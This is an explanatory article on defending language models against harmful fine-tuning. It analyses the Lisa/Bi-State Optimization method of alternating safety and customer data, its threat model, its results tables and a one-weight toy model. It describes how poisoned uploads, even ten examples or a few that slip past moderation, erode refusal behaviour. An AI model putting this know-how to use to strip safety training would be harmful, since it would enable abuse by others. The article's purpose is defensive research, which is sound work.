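# Alternating between safety data and customer data when fine-tuning a language model

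## How customer fine-tuning weakens safety training

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller set of examples, so that it does a particular job better or answers in a particular style. Developers also use it to make a model safe by training it on harmful requests paired with safe answers until it declines such requests, a step known as alignment. When a customer then fine-tunes the aligned model on their own data, the new training can undo much of the alignment, especially if some of the customer's examples are harmful.

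Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Lisa* that the company running the fine-tuning defend a model's safety training by alternating between safety examples and the customer's examples. Judging such a defense requires knowing how customer fine-tuning weakens safety training and how researchers measure the damage.

### Fine-tuning as a service

The provider first aligns a pre-trained model on examples it has collected, called the alignment data. A customer then uploads the user data, which consists of prompts paired with the answers the customer wants, and the provider trains the aligned model on it. Because the provider serves the customized model from its own machines, Huang and colleagues treat the provider as liable for the model's output.

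Such services are still on sale in late 2026, though one of the best-known is closing. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page. Models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. Google made supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on November 20, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Amazon's Bedrock service lets customers tune Amazon's own Nova models, Claude 3 Haiku and a range of Llama 3 models, according to AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. In March, AWS announced reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains on graded answers instead of example answers, for open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b and Qwen2.5 72B (*Amazon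 SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). In May, Microsoft listed GPT-5 as available for reinforcement fine-tuning, with restricted access.

A customer who wants a harmful version of an open-weight model can download the weights and train them independently, so a defense inside the provider's training loop mostly protects customers who meant no harm. Customers can fine-tune a closed model like Gemini 3.8 Flash only through the provider, so a defense there can also stop someone who is trying to make the model harmful.

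### The threat model

Huang and colleagues assume that a fraction p of the customer's data (the "harmful ratio") is harmful and the rest is ordinary data for the customer's task. With p = 0.1, an upload of 5,000 examples contains 500 harmful ones, each pairing a harmful request with an answer that complies. They also assume that the provider cannot easily separate the harmful examples from the ordinary ones.

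That last assumption sounds pessimistic, since providers can and do run filters, but it holds up reasonably well. The moderation model that Huang and colleagues use misses 7.71% of harmful examples, so of those 500 about 39 would get through. Small numbers can be enough. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, recall an earlier attack in which ten harmful examples, trained on for five passes at a cost of under $0.20, broke the safety training of GPT-3.5. (Those ten were the whole upload. Thirty-nine among thousands of ordinary examples is a weaker dose, though hardly a reassuring one.)

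The attacker controls only the training data. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the attacker can upload a dataset, start the job and send prompts to the finished model, but has no access to the weights and no control over the architecture, loss function or optimization. The provider can therefore change how it trains, as long as the model still does the job the customer paid for. A company may also supply harmful examples without knowing it, for instance by uploading two years of unread chat logs.

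### Losses, gradient steps and adapters

Training needs a number that measures how badly the model does on an example, and that number is the loss. For a prompt x and a desired answer made of tokens y₁, …, yₙ (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), the standard choice is the cross-entropy

loss(w) = −(1/n) · Σₜ log P_w(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where w stands for the model's weights and P_w for the probability that the model gives to the next token. The loss is near zero when the model finds the desired answer almost certain, and large when it finds the answer unlikely. Write f(w) for the average loss on the alignment data and h(w) for the average loss on the user data.

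A gradient step takes a small batch of examples, computes the direction in weight space along which their loss falls fastest, and moves the weights a short way in that direction, with the distance set by the learning rate η. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. Plain fine-tuning, or SFT, is supervised fine-tuning on the user data alone. It takes many gradient steps on h and does not use f.

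Most experiments in this area train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, while the main model stays frozen. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists both LoRA and full fine-tuning as options for customers. It describes LoRA as cheaper and needing less data, and full fine-tuning as having higher potential quality. In LoRA, a frozen weight matrix W usually becomes W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is the rank. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix (the size of many in Llama2-7B) and a rank of 8, the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million frozen ones.

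Fine-tuning can make a model unsafe even when its safety-trained weights are frozen. Huang and colleagues train one adapter for alignment, merge it into the model, freeze the result and train a second adapter on the user data. The model still loses its safe behavior, because its behavior depends on the sum of the frozen and added weights, and a small addition can cancel the effect of the frozen ones. The usual word for this loss, "forgetting", is a bit misleading for LoRA, because the aligned weights are all still there and removing the second adapter would restore the aligned model.

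### The default test

Most of the published evidence on the alternating method comes from one experimental design by Huang and colleagues. They start with Llama2-7B, a 2023 Meta model, in its version without chat training. They align it on 10,000 safe examples from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe, for 30 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001. The user data consists of 5,000 examples, by default 90% from SST2 (sentences to be labeled as positive or negative) and 10% unsafe examples from BeaverTails. They train a rank-8 LoRA adapter on this data for 20 epochs, or 20,000 steps, with a batch size of 5 and a learning rate of 0.00001. The optimizer is AdamW, a standard choice that adapts the step size for each weight. Variations use other tasks, such as news classification and grade-school math, and other models of about the same age.

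Fine-tuning accuracy is the finished model's score on the customer's task, here the percentage of 872 unseen SST2 sentences that it labels correctly. The harmful score is the percentage of its answers to 1,000 unseen malicious prompts that a moderation model flags as unsafe, so lower is better. With 1,000 prompts, a harmful score near 40 has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a gap of a point or two between methods is weak evidence of a real difference.

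More recent work often reports an attack success rate instead, which is the share of malicious prompts that the model fails to refuse. Zhang and colleagues take their prompts from a different collection, HEx-PHI, and use a different classifier to judge the answers. An attack success rate of 40% therefore cannot be compared with a harmful score of 40.

A weakness of the design is that the safety examples, harmful examples and test prompts all come from BeaverTails, and the moderation model comes from the same project. A real provider would face harmful data that looks less like its own safety data, which would probably make the problem harder.

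### What happens as the harmful share grows

For plain fine-tuning of the aligned Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues report these figures:

| Harmful ratio | Harmful score | Fine-tuning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.6 | 95.30 |
| 5% | 49.1 | 95.30 |
| 10% | 51.6 | 94.95 |
| 20% | 52.5 | 95.76 |
| 30% | 53.6 | 95.30 |
| 50% | 52.2 | 90.94 |
| 100% | 52.6 | 20.87 |

Most of the damage occurs by the time 5% of the fine-tuning data is harmful. The harmful score rises by 14.5 points up to that level (Huang and colleagues give this as "over 15%"), then by another 4.5 points between 5% and 30%, after which it stays flat. Accuracy hardly changes until half of the data is harmful. A provider that checks only accuracy on the customer's task would therefore miss the damage, because the model scores 95.30% both when fine-tuned on clean data and when the data includes 250 harmful examples.

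The third quantity the paper tracks is the loss on the alignment data. Initial alignment brings this loss almost to zero. After plain fine-tuning, it is higher when the upload contained more harmful data. The paper calls this process forgetting because the model no longer gives high probability to the answers it learned during alignment.

A line of calculus shows why. A small gradient step on the user data moves the weights by −η∇h, and to first order this changes the alignment loss by

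Δf ≈ −η (∇f · ∇h).

Safety improves along with the task if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, but if they point against each other, their dot product is negative and f rises with every step. Harmful examples almost guarantee a negative dot product, because they train the model to give the opposite answer to the same kind of question. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so a step that makes "sure" more likely after a question about stealing a car makes other openings less likely, including those that begin a refusal. Sentiment labels answer a different kind of prompt, so the model can learn them and the harmful answers at once, and its accuracy on sentiment doesn't reveal the loss of safety.

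Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, looked at the same process token by token. They compared an aligned Qwen2.5-7B with its unaligned base version and picked out the 50 tokens whose probability alignment had raised most on harmful questions, including "cannot" and "but". When they fine-tuned the aligned model on math problems mixed with harmful examples, its confidence in these tokens and its safety rate both fell as training went on. To test whether these tokens affected safety, they changed the tokens' probabilities during generation. Boosting the 50 tokens cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, and blocking them raised it to 41.5%, while doing the same to random tokens changed it by less than two percentage points. The boosting result is less informative than the blocking result, because a model pushed towards "cannot" at every word would presumably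 refuse harmless requests too. Still, the findings fit the view that refusal habits form a fairly thin layer that a modest amount of training can wear away.

In Huang and colleagues' results, a Llama2-7B that never went through alignment has a harmful score of 24.1 after fine-tuning on clean SST2 data, unexpectedly lower than the aligned model's 34.6. A plausible explanation is that after 20 epochs of training on sentiment labels, the unaligned model tends to answer malicious prompts with useless text, which a moderation model wouldn't flag. When 5% of the fine-tuning data is harmful, the unaligned model's score rises to 54.9. A low harmful score can therefore result from useless answers as well as from refusals.

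### Harmless data does damage too

In the default test, fine-tuning on clean user data barely changes the aligned model's harmful score, which is 33.9 before training on SST2 and 34.6 after. The effect is larger with newer models and longer answers. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless data for 20 epochs, and its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 14.5% after training on math problems and to 45.0% after training on database queries. Mistral and Qwen models of similar size showed the same pattern. Part of the gap between math and database queries may be due to the amount of training, since the query dataset is several times larger and each epoch on it takes correspondingly more steps.

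Their explanation uses the same dot product. They measured the gradients of safety examples and task examples and found that the two often point in partly opposite directions even when the task is harmless, so ordinary training raises f as a side effect. SST2, with its one-word answers, probably raises f less than most tasks do. Huang and colleagues' aligned model also had less safety to lose than a well-aligned model of 2026, because it gave flagged answers to a third of the malicious prompts even before any customer fine-tuning. Even perfect filtering would not have helped in the runs on math and code, because there was nothing to filter out.

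### Where a defense can act

A provider can intervene before, during or after the customer's training. Methods that act before it, such as Vaccine, harden the model by disturbing its internal representations during alignment. Their advantage is that the provider applies them only once per model, but Huang and colleagues found that enough later training still overcomes the hardening. Methods that act afterwards, such as Antidote, try to find and remove the harmful part of the weight changes. Zhang and colleagues argue that these methods are limited in how much they can repair because they depend on a calibration dataset. Methods that act during the customer's training change the run itself, for instance by mixing safety examples into the upload or, as in Lisa, by alternating between safety data and customer data. They put the loss on the safety data back into the objective while the damage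 is happening, but the provider has to apply them again for every job.

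## Alternating between alignment data and user data

Plain fine-tuning lowers h, the loss on the user data, but does nothing to keep f, the loss on the alignment data, from rising. Huang and colleagues' method, Bi-State Optimization (BSO), trains on both losses during fine-tuning. It takes a block of gradient steps on the alignment data, then a block on the user data, and repeats.

### The objective

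The aim is a single set of weights that does well on both datasets:

minimize f(w) + h(w).

Both losses are averages, so they count equally regardless of how many examples each dataset holds. A very large customer upload therefore doesn't outweigh the safety data, as it would if the provider pooled the two datasets.

The customer's harmful examples are still in h, though, so the objective partly rewards harmful answers. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model either refuses a harmful request, with probability s, or complies. The safety examples then add −log s to the objective, and the harmful share p of the user data adds −p · log(1 − s). The total is smallest at s = 1/(1 + p). With p = 0.1, the model that minimizes the total still complies about 9% of the time, and with p = 0.3 about 23%. Plain fine-tuning has only the second term, so its best model always complies.

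So adding f should help a great deal, but as long as harmful examples remain in the upload, even perfect optimization doesn't produce a fully safe model. (The percentages are only a rough guide. Real requests differ from one another, and a model could learn to comply with some kinds and refuse others.)

### The loop

In plain words, the algorithm is:

```
start from the aligned model's weights w
repeat T times:
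    repeat K1 times:              # alignment state
        draw a batch of alignment data
        g = gradient of f on the batch
        w = optimizer_step(w, g)
    repeat K2 times:              # user state
        draw a batch of user data
        g = gradient of h on the batch
        w = optimizer_step(w, g)
deliver w
```

With plain gradient descent and small steps, one pass through the outer loop, called a cycle, moves the weights by about −η(K1∇f + K2∇h). When K1 and K2 are equal, this is the direction in which f + h falls fastest, so alternating approximates training on the sum without computing both gradients at the same step. The approximation gets worse as K1 and K2 grow, because the weights move further before the user state begins, which changes ∇h.

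Huang and colleagues don't state T, the number of cycles. Plain fine-tuning in their default test takes 20,000 steps. If BSO with 500 steps in each state also takes 20,000 steps in total, it runs for 20 cycles and spends only 10,000 steps on the customer's data. If it still spends 20,000 steps on the customer's data, it runs for 40 cycles and takes 40,000 steps in total. They say that the equal split requires more computation, which suggests the longer run but doesn't confirm it.

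### Ending on the user data

The loop ends with K2 steps on the user data, and no safety steps follow before the model is delivered. With K2 = 500 and a batch size of 5, those final steps use 2,500 examples, of which about 250 are harmful when p = 0.1.

A one-weight example shows why this matters. Let the safety loss be f = w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0, and the customer-task loss be h = (w − 1)²/2, which is lowest at w = 1. Their sum is lowest at w = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.001 and 500 steps per state, each state moves the weight about 39% of the way to that state's optimum. After a few cycles, the weight swings between 0.38 at the end of each alignment state and 0.62 at the end of each user state. The loop ends after a user state, so the final weight is 0.62 and f is 0.19, compared with 0.125 at w = 0.5 and 0.07 at the end of an alignment state.

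Shorter blocks narrow the swing, but running more cycles doesn't remove it. With 50 steps per state, the weight moves only between 0.49 and 0.51, so it hardly matters where the run stops. With 5,000 steps per state, the weight moves almost all the way from one optimum to the other, and the delivered model is close to the result of plain fine-tuning. A learning rate that shrinks over the run would also narrow the swing.

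A provider could add one more alignment state at the end. This would take little compute and should lower f, but it might reduce accuracy on the customer's task. Huang and colleagues don't report testing it. Either way, the provider should test the safety of the weights it delivers, because a checkpoint saved after an alignment state will tend to look safer than the model the customer receives.

### Safety examples, optimizer and adapter

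For the alignment state, Huang and colleagues reuse all 10,000 BeaverTails examples from the initial alignment. Each block of 500 steps uses 2,500 of them. Both datasets have the same loss and the same template of instruction, input and response, so switching states only requires the training code to take batches from the other dataset.

Reusing the old examples is convenient but may not be the best choice. After 30 passes over them in the initial alignment, f starts near zero, so there is little to correct in the first alignment state. Despite the near-zero loss on these examples, the model still gave flagged answers to a third of unseen malicious prompts, so it had partly memorized the answers without learning to refuse in general. It might learn more per step from new safety examples, but Huang and colleagues don't compare new examples with reused ones.

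The optimizer is a less obvious choice. AdamW doesn't step along the raw gradient g. It keeps two running averages for every weight,

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²,

and moves each weight by roughly −η · m/√v (leaving out weight decay and a correction for the first few steps). If these averages carry over at a switch, the new state begins with a memory of the old one. At the usual settings of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the old m is practically gone after 50 steps, but the old v still has about 61% of its original weight after 500. Suppose harmful user data produces larger gradients than half-memorized safety data. The leftover v would then make the safety steps smaller than a fresh optimizer would make them. Resetting isn't neutral either, since a fresh AdamW starts by moving almost every weight by the full learning rate, however small its gradient.

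Huang and colleagues don't specify whether they keep the optimizer's state or reset it when they switch datasets. Their pseudocode calls the same optimizer step for both datasets and contains no reset, which suggests that one optimizer runs throughout. The code for *Vaccine*, an earlier defense whose two-adapter setup they follow, builds on the standard Hugging Face trainer, which normally keeps one optimizer for a whole run. They therefore probably carry the state over, but someone reproducing the method should try both.

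Both states update only the second adapter, which is added after alignment. The pseudocode has a single w that both states change, although the paper's term "Double-LoRA" could suggest one adapter for each state. Sharing the adapter matters because the safety steps have to correct the same weights that the user steps have just changed.

### Mixing, repairing afterwards or alternating

A provider with a set of safety examples can also mix them into the customer's data, or train on them after the customer's run.

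VLGuard mixes alignment data into the user data. It was designed for models that read images as well as text, and Huang and colleagues adapt it to language models to compare it with their own method. They describe SafeInstr as similar. Their version of VLGuard adds 1,000 alignment examples to the fine-tuning data. If these come on top of the 5,000 user examples, a sixth of the training data is alignment data, and a shuffled batch of five contains none about 40% of the time. Even so, the model rarely goes more than a few steps without seeing an alignment example, whereas BSO at 500/500 trains it on user data alone for 500 steps at a time.

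Mixing also changes the weighting. If q is the share of safety examples in the pool, the average step lowers q · f + (1 − q) · h. When q is 1/6, the user loss h counts five times as much as the alignment loss f, whereas equal blocks weight them equally. The provider can correct this by adding or repeating safety examples, so the difference comes from the settings and isn't a reason to prefer or avoid mixing itself.

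Training on safety data after the customer's fine-tuning leaves the customer's run unchanged, which is useful if the provider can't change its training code. ForgetFilter starts this way, with alignment, fine-tuning and then alignment again. According to Huang and colleagues, it then uses statistics from the model to filter out the harmful examples and fine-tunes once more on the rest. Without those extra steps, nothing protects the customer's task during the final safety phase. In the one-weight example, a long enough repair phase returns w to 0, which makes the model very safe but useless to the customer. A shorter phase might leave w at a reasonable value, but the provider has to find the right length for each job.

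Alternating is almost the same as mixing when training switches datasets after every step. With a single long cycle, it amounts to additional safety training followed by ordinary fine-tuning. Whether it has any advantage over mixing therefore depends largely on how many steps are spent on each dataset before switching, and the theory that Huang and colleagues cite in its favor doesn't resolve this question.

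### What theory says about alternating

The theory comes from Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*. They study a model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) and then supervised fine-tuning. DPO, a common way to align a model, trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The two stages therefore match the case where a provider aligns a model and then fine-tunes it on customer data.

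They evaluate each method by a weighted sum of the two losses, λ · f_DPO + (1 − λ) · f_SFT, where λ is between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of the preference loss. They prove two results about the gap between the value a method reaches and the lowest possible value.

On some datasets, sequential training (T steps of DPO followed by T steps of fine-tuning) leaves a gap that stays above some constant for every λ strictly between 0 and 1, however large T becomes. This is because the second phase keeps pulling the weights towards its own optimum. The same happens in the one-weight example, where a long user phase leaves w at 1 and f + h at 0.5, twice the minimum of 0.25. The theorem is only that such datasets exist, so sequential training may work well on others.

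ALRIGHT is an alternating training method that chooses each step at random, taking a DPO step with probability λ and a fine-tuning step otherwise. With a learning rate proportional to 1/√T, the expected gap is at most a constant times log T/√T, so a long enough run comes arbitrarily close to the chosen trade-off.

Huang and colleagues claim too much when they take this as showing that the alternating form used in BSO is superior. The proof covers alternation by coin flip, which makes every step, on average, a step on the weighted sum. It does not cover 500-step blocks, in which every step is on the same loss. The swing in the one-weight example shows that fixed blocks at a fixed learning rate can leave a gap that never closes.

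The proofs also treat the language model as a linear softmax, in which the weights enter each answer's score linearly. This is exact if only the output layer is trained. For LoRA, Fernando and colleagues offer the result as insight and turn to experiments. The difference between DPO and the cross-entropy loss on safe answers is less of a concern, because both losses are convex in the linear model and the same kind of argument should work. Neither theorem covers harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. Closing the gap would only bring the model to the minimum of the objective, which isn't fully safe when the upload is poisoned.

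Their experiments support joint training over sequential training more clearly than they support alternating over mixing. They trained Llama3-8B with LoRA on human preference data and instruction data, then had GPT-4-Turbo compare its answers with reference answers from the preference data. At three settings of the trade-off, the sequentially trained model won between 57% and 66% of comparisons. ALRIGHT won between 86% and 88%, and mixing the two losses at every step won between 82% and 88%. ALRIGHT was ahead of mixing at two settings and slightly behind at the third. The experiments tested how well people would like the answers and did not involve an attacker.

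Their main argument against mixing is that it requires more computation. DPO and fine-tuning need data in different formats, and computing both losses at each step increased running time by over 50% on Pythia-1B, a smaller model. This argument mostly doesn't apply to BSO, because its safety examples and user examples are both prompts with a single desired answer, so they can share a batch with hardly any extra computation per example.

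Another of their experiments has some bearing on block length. A second method, MAXRIGHT, takes each step on whichever loss is further from its optimum after weighting. To save time, it can update this comparison only occasionally and use old values in between. When Fernando and colleagues updated it only every 1,000 steps, the losses swung widely and the model drifted away from the intended trade-off. Frequent updates kept the model close to that trade-off but took longer. A provider could similarly switch to safety data whenever f rises past a limit, instead of after a fixed number of steps.

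### The first result

Huang and colleagues first tried BSO with K1 = K2 = 500 on their default test.

| Harmful ratio | Harmful score, plain fine-tuning | Harmful score, BSO | Reduction (points) | Fine-tuning accuracy, BSO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.6 | 34.4 | 0.2 | 95.76 |
| 5% | 49.1 | 41.7 | 7.4 | 96.33 |
| 10% | 51.6 | 46.0 | 5.6 | 96.44 |
| 20% | 52.5 | 49.0 | 3.5 | 95.99 |
| 30% | 53.6 | 50.2 | 3.4 | 95.53 |
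| 40% | 52.8 | 50.7 | 2.1 | 95.41 |

The paper's text describes these results as a reduction of up to 4.2 points with an accuracy loss of up to 0.69 points, but neither number matches the results table. In the table, the largest reduction is 7.4 points, and BSO's accuracy is higher than plain fine-tuning's except at a harmful ratio of 40%, where it is 0.23 points lower. The score of 46.0 at 10% also appears in the separate table of step allocations, so the results table is probably right and the text out of date.

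The difference between two harmful scores has a standard error of roughly 2 points. The reductions at 5% and 10% are large enough to take seriously. The reduction at 40% on its own could be due to chance, but all six differences are reductions.

BSO's benefit shrinks quickly as the share of harmful examples in the upload rises. At a harmful ratio of 5%, BSO removes about half of the increase in harmful score that those examples cause. At 10% it removes a third, and at 40% about an eighth. Some decline is to be expected, because a larger p shifts the minimum of the objective, f + h, towards compliance.

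If both methods ran for the same total number of steps, BSO trained on half as much harmful data, but this probably explains little of its lower harmful score. In another of the paper's experiments, plain fine-tuning on a smaller set of user data with the same 10% harmful share already reached a harmful score of 51.0 after 8,000 steps, so cutting the user steps from 20,000 to 10,000 would hardly have lowered the score.

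Alternating compares less favorably with mixing. VLGuard, the mixing method, scores within about two points of alternating at every harmful ratio tested for both, and it uses far fewer safety examples. At 500/500, half of the provider's training steps use safety data, which is a lot for removing a third of the damage at the default harmful ratio.

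## Splitting the steps between the two states

An alignment step takes about as much computing time as a step on the user data but doesn't help with the customer's task. A job with 20,000 user steps takes 40,000 steps in total at 500/500, but only about 22,200 at 100/900. A provider with many jobs to run therefore wants a small K1, but BSO protects the model less as K1 shrinks.

### Harmful scores at each split

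Huang and colleagues varied the split on their default test, with 10% harmful data and K1 + K2 fixed at 1,000:

| K1/K2 | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| 1000/0 | 34.0 |
| 900/100 | 37.3 |
| 700/300 | 42.2 |
| 500/500 | 46.0 |
| 300/700 | 46.4 |
| 100/900 | 48.4 |
| 0/1000 | 51.6 |

The paper's introduction reports an effect of up to 17.6% from cutting alignment steps, which is the difference in points between the top and bottom rows. Neither of those runs alternates. The 1000/0 run never trains on the customer's data, so its model can't do the customer's job, and the 0/1000 run is plain fine-tuning. The five runs that do alternate differ by up to 11.1 points, which is still about five times the standard error of a difference between two scores.

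Most of the spread is on the side of the table that a provider wouldn't choose. Moving from 900/100 to 500/500 adds 8.7 points, while going from there to 100/900 adds only 2.4, which is close to the standard error. Elsewhere in the paper, 100/900 scores 49.0 on the same test instead of 48.4. The small difference is more believable because it recurs at other harmful ratios: 100/900 scores worse than 500/500 by 4.3 points at 5% harmful data, by 1.7 at 20% and by 0.4 at 30%. A smaller K1 probably reduces safety slightly in this range, partly because 500/500 wasn't protecting the model very well.

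The aligned model scored 33.9 before any of this training, and the 1000/0 split, which only adds steps on the same safety examples, did not improve that score. With this alignment data, BSO can therefore at best keep the model near 34. About a fifth of the damage from plain fine-tuning remains at 900/100, about two thirds at 500/500, and about four fifths at 100/900.

Huang and colleagues don't report BSO's accuracy on the customer's task at each split, so they don't show how much a large K1 lowers it. The drop may be small on this task, since Lisa at 900/100 still labels 94.61% of the sentences correctly.

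### The excess-drift conjecture

To find out why short alignment states work badly, Huang and colleagues tracked three quantities during training.

The alignment loss f(w) climbs steeply over the run when K1 is small, and it stays lowest at 900/100.

The norm of the summed gradient, ‖∇f(w) + ∇h(w)‖, is zero wherever the objective f + h is flat, including at a minimum, so a norm that falls towards zero suggests that the run is converging. The norm falls steadily to near zero only in the 900/100 run. In a later plot of BSO with few alignment steps, it drops at first and then starts to rise.

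Drift is the distance between the weights at the end of one state and those at the end of the previous one. It is smallest at 900/100. With few alignment steps, drift declines over the run but remains considerable after 20,000 steps.

Huang and colleagues conjecture from these curves that excess drift causes the failure. If each state moves the weights a long way, the model can reach a point that suits one loss without regard to the other. Keeping the moves small prevents this. Their confidence in this explanation varies. They call it a conjecture alongside the data and "a probable reason" in the abstract, while in the list of contributions they write that drift "appears to be the root cause".

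This is still a conjecture, because the comparison never varied drift alone. The split changed all three quantities together, along with several other things. A run that is losing its safety training will usually also have weights that are moving a lot, whichever comes first.

Other research partly supports the conjecture. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a model's attack success rate rose from 0% to 83.0% after fine-tuning on harmless data. Avoiding the gradients that conflicted most with safety reduced the rate only to 54.2%. Conflicting gradients made the damage worse, but ordinary movement of the weights was enough to disrupt refusals without them.

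Distance alone is a poor predictor, however. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) shifted the weights of open-source models in random directions. Each model kept its safety within a region around its original weights and lost it abruptly outside that region. Two moves of the same length can therefore have very different effects, depending on where they start.

The direction in which the weights move also matters. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model on unsafe data and called the resulting change in weights a "danger direction". Pushing the weights along such a direction made the model less safe. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and measured how far it moved along two danger directions. Early in the run it moved quickly, reaching a projection of about 6.0, while its safety score fell from about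 5 to 4. Later the movement slowed, but the score fell below 1. Movement along a corresponding safety direction stayed near zero throughout.

These papers measure how far the weights move from their starting values, whereas Huang and colleagues measure how far the weights move from one state to the next. A model's weights can change little between states and still be far from their starting values.

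### More steps on harmful data

Every cycle has 1,000 steps, so a smaller K1 means a larger K2 and more training on harmful examples. The runs in this comparison presumably share a total length, because the 1000/0 run takes no user steps and could never complete a fixed number of them. If that length is 20,000 steps, as in plain fine-tuning, the 900/100 run goes through the user data twice and the 100/900 run goes through it 18 times.

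Another experiment in the paper allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. Huang and colleagues ran plain fine-tuning on uploads of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, all with 10% harmful data. Twenty passes over these uploads take 4,000, 8,000, 12,000, 16,000 and 20,000 steps, and the harmful scores were 44.7, 51.0, 51.4, 52.0 and 51.6. Interpolating between them, with the aligned model's 33.9 at zero steps, gives a plain fine-tuning score to set beside each split:

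| K1/K2 | User steps out of 20,000 | Plain fine-tuning after as many steps (estimate) | BSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900/100 | 2,000 | 39 | 37.3 |
| 700/300 | 6,000 | 48 | 42.2 |
| 500/500 | 10,000 | 51 | 46.0 |
| 300/700 | 14,000 | 52 | 46.4 |
| 100/900 | 18,000 | 52 | 48.4 |

The estimates for plain fine-tuning cover about as wide a range as BSO's scores. BSO is ahead by two to six points at every split, with no clear trend. On these figures, the 900/100 model is safer mainly because it has seen far less harmful data, and alternating itself contributes a few points whatever split the provider chooses.

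The estimate is crude because a smaller upload contains fewer distinct harmful examples, repeated more often, and because the first row relies on linear interpolation between two distant points. It still accounts for the shape of the results. Plain fine-tuning does nearly all its damage in the first 8,000 steps, and BSO's scores also rise quickly while K2 is small and then level off. A cleaner experiment would give every split the same number of user steps and vary the number of alignment steps interleaved with them.

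### Unequal blocks in the one-weight example

With the earlier one-weight example, where f = w²/2, h = (w − 1)²/2 and the learning rate is 0.001, we can separate effects that the experiment mixes.

The gradient of f is w, so each alignment step multiplies w by 0.999. The gradient of h is w − 1, so each user step multiplies the remaining distance to 1 by 0.999. Write a = 0.999^K1 and b = 0.999^K2. One cycle then takes w to

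1 − b(1 − a·w).

After many cycles the weight ends each cycle where it began. Setting the expression equal to w and solving gives the weight at the end of a user state, which is the one the provider delivers:

w = (1 − b)/(1 − ab).

At the end of an alignment state the weight is a times this value. For the five splits that alternate, the results are:

| K1/K2 | End of alignment state | End of user state | Swing between them | f at delivery |
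|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900/100 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.089 | 0.01 |
| 700/300 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.207 | 0.08 |
| 500/500 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.245 | 0.19 |
| 300/700 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.207 | 0.32 |
| 100/900 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.089 | 0.44 |

Two separate effects push the delivered weight away from 0.5, where f + h is smallest.

Unequal steps change the objective. With nine user steps for every alignment step, the run approximately minimizes K1·f + K2·h instead of f + h. The minimum of that weighted sum is at w = K2/(K1 + K2), which is 0.9 for 100/900 and 0.1 for 900/100. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, proved the matching result for federated learning, where many devices train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the copies. For quadratic losses of this kind and a small enough learning rate,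 the average settles at the minimum of a sum that weights each device's loss by its number of steps. Averaging differs from alternating, but the bias arises in the same way.

The theory that Huang and colleagues cite in support of alternation leads to the same expectation. In the coin-flip method of Fernando and colleagues, taking an alignment step with probability 0.1 on average trains the model on 0.1·f + 0.9·h. A provider should therefore expect weaker safety at 100/900, and excess drift isn't needed to explain it. In the simplified case where a model either refuses a harmful request or complies, with p = 0.1, the best model for the weighted objective complies about 9% of the time at 500/500 and about 47% of the time at 100/900.

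The other effect is a pull towards whichever state came last. At 100/900 the weighted objective is smallest at 0.9, but the delivered weight is 0.94, because the run stops after 900 steps in one direction. *Incremental Gradient, Subgradient, and Proximal Methods for Convex Optimization* (Bertsekas, 2015) describes the general pattern for methods that cycle through the parts of a sum. With a small constant step size, different points in the cycle typically converge to different limits, and the size of the oscillation is roughly proportional to the step size. The pull can be strong. When Fernando and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on preference data and then on instruction data, the final model leaned towards the instruction data even when the preference phase had five times the weight in the schedule.

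At 100/900, the change of objective caused by the uneven step ratio raises the safety loss f much more than the final pull does. The loss is 0.125 at w = 0.5 and 0.405 at w = 0.9, and the pull of the last user state raises it further to 0.441. The step ratio therefore accounts for almost nine tenths of the increase. At 500/500 the ratio is even, so the whole increase comes from the last state.

The swing column fits the conjecture poorly. Drift is largest at the equal split and exactly the same at 100/900 and 900/100, even though f is about 39 times as high at 100/900. So in this example, drift between states is a very weak indicator of safety.

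Huang and colleagues measured the least drift at 900/100, so their model doesn't share this symmetry. There are at least two plausible reasons. Their run starts from the aligned model, which corresponds to w = 0, and in the example the first user state moves the weight by 0.59 at 100/900 but only 0.10 at 900/100. Their safety examples are also half-memorized and may produce smaller gradients than the user data, in which case drift would partly reflect the number of user steps in each cycle.

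The two effects need different remedies. Shorter blocks or a shrinking learning rate reduce the pull of the last state, as they do when the blocks are equal. At 10/90, the example gives 0.904 instead of 0.939. Bertsekas also mentions keeping the step size constant while gradually making the method less incremental, which for BSO could mean shortening the blocks as the run goes on. None of these changes corrects the objective, and the weight stays near 0.9.

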